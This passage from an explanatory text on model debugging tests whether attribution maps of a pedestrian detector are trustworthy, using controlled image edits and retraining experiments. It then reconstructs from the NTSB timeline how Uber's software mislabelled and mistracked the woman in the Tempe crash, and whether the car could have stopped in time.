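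Before grouping the maps, she crops each one to the area around the pedestrian and scales it to a standard size. Otherwise, the groups might only reflect where in the image people were standing. Two groups stand out. The maps highlight the white stripes of a crossing under the pedestrian's feet in 180 of the successes, and a nearby street lamp in 70 of the misses.

She states two hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. If the detector relies on the stripes, removing them should make it miss some pedestrians it had found, and adding them should help it find some it had missed. If lamps cause misses, dimming them should also help it find people it had missed.

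When an engineer edits an image to test the detector, the edit can affect the detector for unrelated reasons. For each edit, she therefore needs a control in which she edits an equally large area that should not matter.

| Change to the image | Pedestrians found before | Pedestrians found after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stripes | 200 of 200 | 148 |
| Control: repaint plain road nearby | 200 of 200 | 196 |
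| Add stripes under a missed pedestrian | 0 of 200 | 70 |
| Control: repaint plain road under a missed pedestrian | 0 of 200 | 6 |
| Dim the lamp | 0 of 70 | 2 |
| Control: darken a patch of sky | 0 of 70 | 2 |

The stripes clearly matter, but the lamp does not seem to, although it was just as prominent in the maps. The procedure has therefore exposed a misleading map. If she had trusted it, she might have spent months collecting pictures of street lamps. The method may have highlighted the lamp because of its strong edges, or because several lamps had the same effect, so dimming one changed nothing. She can check the second possibility by dimming all of them.

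**Retrain.** Extra training data often helps regardless of its content, so she trains two new versions to compare, one with 10,000 more ordinary pictures and one with 10,000 pictures of pedestrians away from crossings. She could instead penalise the network whenever its map highlights stripes, an option listed in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021). But, as with the retrained driving policy described earlier, the network could still rely on the stripes despite the penalty, so she would need a test that doesn't use those maps.

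**Retest.** She runs all three versions on the recordings she put aside.

| | Original | More ordinary pictures | More pictures away from crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed at crossings | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Pedestrians missed elsewhere | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Detections lost when stripes are removed | 26% | 25% | 7% |
| False alarms per 1,000 images | 12 | 12 | 13 |

With the targeted pictures, the detector misses a third fewer people away from crossings than with the ordinary ones, and it now depends much less on stripes. It misses slightly more people at crossings and has slightly more false alarms. Before using it in a car, she has to find out whether these increases are due to chance and whether the car drives more safely in a simulator.

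*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes measuring the value of explanations by how much a model improves after people use them. A fair test here would need a second team to debug the same detector without maps, and that team might do just as well. If the recordings are labelled to show whether each pedestrian was on a crossing, a simple comparison of miss rates (1% against 5%) reveals the problem. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that studying how a model handles its validation data can serve the same purpose as an attribution tool. Maps are most likely to add something when nobody has recorded the relevant feature, as with the horse tag.

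### What explained the crash in Tempe

Accident investigators also work offline, and they may have only one failure to study. In the Tempe case, the NTSB asked Uber for a playback of the car's sensor and driving data and built a timeline from it. The timeline, which does not use attribution maps, lists the car's speed, the detected object's label and predicted path, and the system's actions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
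|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |

The log shows the fault fairly directly. After most changes of label, the software no longer had the woman's earlier track and predicted that she would stay where she was. Once it had kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. In these rows, it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

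The NTSB also describes the crosswalk problem differently from IEEE Spectrum. According to its report, the software could label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians but did not assume they intended to cross. If it had labelled the woman a pedestrian continuously, it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

Logged speeds also make it possible to estimate when the car could still have stopped. Uber limited automatic braking to $b = 7$ metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by no more than $j = 5$ metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took $t_1 = b/j = 1.4$ seconds to build up. From a speed $v$, the stopping distance is

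$$d = v t_1 - \frac{j t_1^3}{6} + \frac{(v - j t_1^2/2)^2}{2b}$$

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second) and was just under 50 metres from the woman. By this formula, it needed about 42 metres to stop. If the software had predicted her path correctly then and braked at once, the car could have stopped in time within the software's own limits.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. *Blind Spot*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives its speed then as 40 mph. It would have been roughly 21 metres away and needed about 35 metres to stop. When harder braking was needed than the limits allowed, Uber's design delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If a collision was then unavoidable, the car only slowed gradually and sounded an alert. In Tempe, the delay left about 0.2 seconds before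 impact.

A heat map might have helped engineers with the narrower question of why the lidar classifier switched from "vehicle" to "other". They could have mapped the classifier's output just before and after the switch, then edited the recorded laser points to test any explanation they found. But no map of the classifier could have revealed that the software discarded the tracking history, because that happened outside the classifier.

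Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes, according to the NTSB. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.
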